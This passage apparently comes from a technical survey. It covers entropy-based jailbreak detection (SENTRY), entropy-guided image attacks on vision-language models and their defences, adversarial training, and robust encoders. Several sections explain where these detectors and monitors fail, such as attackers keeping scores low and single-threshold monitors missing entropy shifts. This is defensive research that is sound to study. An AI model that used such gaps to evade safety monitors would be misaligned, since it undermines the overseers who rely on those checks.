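Here pᵢ is the probability of the token the model chose. The weight wᵢ depends on how much the meaning of the sentence changes without that token, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the response is "The cat slept", with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If "The" has a surprisal of 2 nats and the other words 0.1 each, the score is 0.29. If "cat" has the surprisal of 2 instead, the score is 1.24. The unweighted average is 0.73 in both cases.

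In the paper, a token's "entropy" is −log pᵢ, which is only the surprisal of the chosen token. SENTRY could therefore miss an attack that spreads probability over many unlikely tokens but leaves the top token's probability unchanged. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.5 and 50 others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65 nats, but the top token's surprisal is only 0.69 nats. If there are just two tokens, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the top token's surprisal is almost the same, 0.67 nats, but the entropy is about a quarter as large.

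The main test used 50 ordinary prompts, 50 openly harmful requests and 50 harmful requests in altered form. SENTRY's threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores for ordinary prompts. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that came from successful attacks, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged. Each typical score is the average of the middle half of a group's scores.

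| Model | Typical score, ordinary | Typical score, altered | SENTRY: precision, recall | Unweighted average: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.76, 0.94 | 0.76, 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.72, 1.00 | 0.53, 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 1.22 | 0.62, 0.98 | 0.54, 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.53, 0.98 | 0.43, 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.55, 0.28 |
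| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.82, 0.68 | 0, 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.70, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.60 |

SENTRY found nearly all the successful attacks on the Llama models, but also raised many false alarms. On Llama 3 8B, the figures imply about 19 false alarms among the 100 other prompts, compared with about 44 for the unweighted average. Weighting by importance helped on most models, but not on Llama 2 or Vicuna.

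Vicuna's responses to altered prompts scored slightly lower than its responses to ordinary ones, even though 96% of the attacks succeeded. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak safety training. They judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching for common refusal phrases, which is less reliable for Vicuna and Mistral because those models have no standard refusal.

A larger test with 200 prompts of each kind gave similar results. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the Llama and Mistral models, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. SENTRY beat Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, on all seven models in this test. However, both detectors were given only ten tokens, and Llama Guard needs more text to classify a response well.

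By design, the threshold flags a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set it, and it may flag more in practice. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored 2,000 other harmless prompts on Llama 3 8B, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.13 to 0.34, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for the original 50. They consider the 50 prompts representative enough, but the threshold of 0.21 would probably flag about half of the larger set.

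The tests also don't include harmless requests in the same altered form. Some of the extra uncertainty may come from the unusual style of the prompts, in which case SENTRY would flag innocent users who write that way. Rubenbauer and colleagues also assume that attackers won't try to keep the score low.

### Two defences against the Entropy-Guided Attack

He and colleagues tested two existing defences, R-TPT and SafeDecoding, against two attacks. MIE raises entropy at every position, while their own Entropy-Guided Attack (EGA) concentrates on uncertain positions. R-TPT uses entropy to guide changes to the prompt while the model is in use, and SafeDecoding changes how the model selects tokens. The table averages the results over the three vision-language models in their main tests.

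| Attack and defence | Captions made wrong | Drop in CIDEr | Harmful captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIE, no defence | 93.89% | 0.89 | 14.34% |
| MIE, R-TPT | 76.12% | 0.54 | 6.43% |
| MIE, SafeDecoding | 68.34% | 0.41 | 2.51% |
| EGA, no defence | 93.97% | 0.87 | 36.73% |
| EGA, R-TPT | 64.28% | 0.47 | 19.53% |
| EGA, SafeDecoding | 52.19% | 0.34 | 11.46% |

The defences SafeDecoding and R-TPT both helped, but the attacks still made more than half the captions wrong. SafeDecoding worked better on every measure and reduced the share of harmful outputs under EGA by about two thirds.

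He and colleagues write that the defences reduced the success of the two attacks by similar margins, but their figures show a larger effect on EGA. Its success rate fell by 30 percentage points with R-TPT and 42 with SafeDecoding, while MIE's fell by 18 and 26. EGA may be easier to disrupt because it relies on fewer positions. It still produced more harmful captions than MIE under both defences.

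The comparison omits the defences' effect on clean images. If a defence worsens clean captions and the clean score reflects this, the drop in CIDEr shrinks even when attacked captions don't improve. The undefended harmful share for EGA is also about two points above the average in the paper's main results, so small differences may not be meaningful.

He and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about either defence. Such an attacker could optimise the image with the defence in place, so the results may overstate the protection. Entropy is also a limited guide because lowering it makes an existing error more certain.

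### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. The trainer first uses an attack such as PGD to find a harmful change δ to each training image, then updates the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. The goal is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The usual loss is cross-entropy, so the trained model resists misclassification. In a 2024 paper, Ledda and colleagues asked whether this training also protects the model's uncertainty estimates.

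Their argument uses two classes. Let z be the true probability of class A for an input and α the probability the model gives it. Ordinary training minimises the average cross-entropy, which is lowest when α = z. Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by β. The loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

and its minimum is at

α = z − β(2z − 1)

The best α is closer to 0.5 than z is, so adversarial training makes the model less confident. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best α is 0.74. The table shows what an attacker could do to the two models by changing the probability by up to 0.2 in either direction.

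| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class A | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Entropy before the attack | 0.325 | 0.573 |
| Lowest entropy under attack | 0 | 0.227 |
| Highest entropy under attack | 0.611 | 0.690 |
| Range | 0.611 | 0.463 |

The adversarially trained model has a narrower range of entropy than the ordinary model, but a higher maximum. Adversarial training protects against a rise in entropy mainly if it also reduces β, the amount by which an attacker can change the prediction. Ledda and colleagues link β to entropy through misclassification. With two classes, an attack must pass through the point of highest entropy to change the answer, so preventing the change also keeps the entropy below its maximum.

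The connection is weaker with more classes. If the top class has probability 0.3 and nine others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.15 nats, or 93% of the maximum, but the predicted class is unchanged. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between attack and defence.

They then measured 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. For each of 8,000 images per dataset, they used 150 steps of PGD to maximize the entropy and, separately, to minimize it. The difference between the two results is the uncertainty span, and a smaller span means the attacker has less control. The table gives the average span for selected classifiers, in nats and as a share of the maximum entropy.

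| Classifier | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most accurate under attack | 71.07% | 0.368 (16%) |
| CIFAR-10, smallest reliable span | 52.48% | 0.335 (15%) |
| CIFAR-10, largest span | 63.89% | 0.920 (40%) |
| ImageNet, most accurate under attack | 59.56% | 1.797 (26%) |
| ImageNet, smallest span | 58.48% | 1.348 (20%) |
| ImageNet, largest span | 29.22% | 2.272 (33%) |

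One CIFAR-10 classifier had a smaller span, 0.149 nats, but Ledda and colleagues consider that result unreliable because the classifier's design interferes with gradient-based attacks. Among the other classifiers, they found only a slight relationship between resistance to misclassification and resistance to changes in uncertainty.

A small span also does not always indicate a good uncertainty estimate. A classifier that gave every image a uniform prediction would have a span of zero. The CIFAR-10 classifier with the smallest reliable span has a milder form of this problem, since its average confidence on clean images was about 39 percentage points below its accuracy.

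The averages can also hide differences between images. On four CIFAR-10 classifiers, attacks meant to raise entropy split the images into two groups, one with prediction entropy near 0.1 nats and the other near 1.6. The training had protected predictions in the first group well but left those in the second exposed.

The paper concludes that existing robust models can replace a special defence for uncertainty. But its tables include no undefended classifiers, so they can't show how much of the resistance comes from adversarial training. Protection also varied between classifiers when the attacker lowered the entropy of unfamiliar photographs to disguise them as familiar ones. With a budget of 8/255, the probability that an unfamiliar photograph had higher entropy than a familiar one fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 on five classifiers, and to 0.35 on a sixth.

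Adversarial training may make detection harder because it raises the entropy of clean predictions. On four of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, clean images had entropies spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.8 nats. A monitor with a single threshold would miss an attack that raised an image's entropy from 0.6 to 1.6 nats, a large change for that image, because the result would still be within the normal range.

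### Robust image encoders

Adversarial training can also be applied to just the image encoder of a vision-language model. *Robust CLIP* trains an encoder so that its vectors for an altered image stay close to the original encoder's vectors for the clean image. The language model then doesn't need to be retrained.

This approach should help against entropy attacks even if the encoder's training doesn't include any. Pixel changes affect a token's probability only through the encoder, so if its output vectors barely move, any attack has less influence on the text, whether it targets entropy, cross-entropy or margin. He and colleagues' images transferred better to larger models with the same or similar encoders, which fits this idea.

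The protection would probably be partial. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift in the vectors could still change the top token. An entropy attack may also find changes that the attack used in training missed, because it follows a different gradient. He and colleagues tested EGA on standard versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5, and report no results for a model with a robust encoder. A direct test would keep the language model and perturbation budget fixed, replace the encoder, and compare entropy and cross-entropy attacks on both versions.
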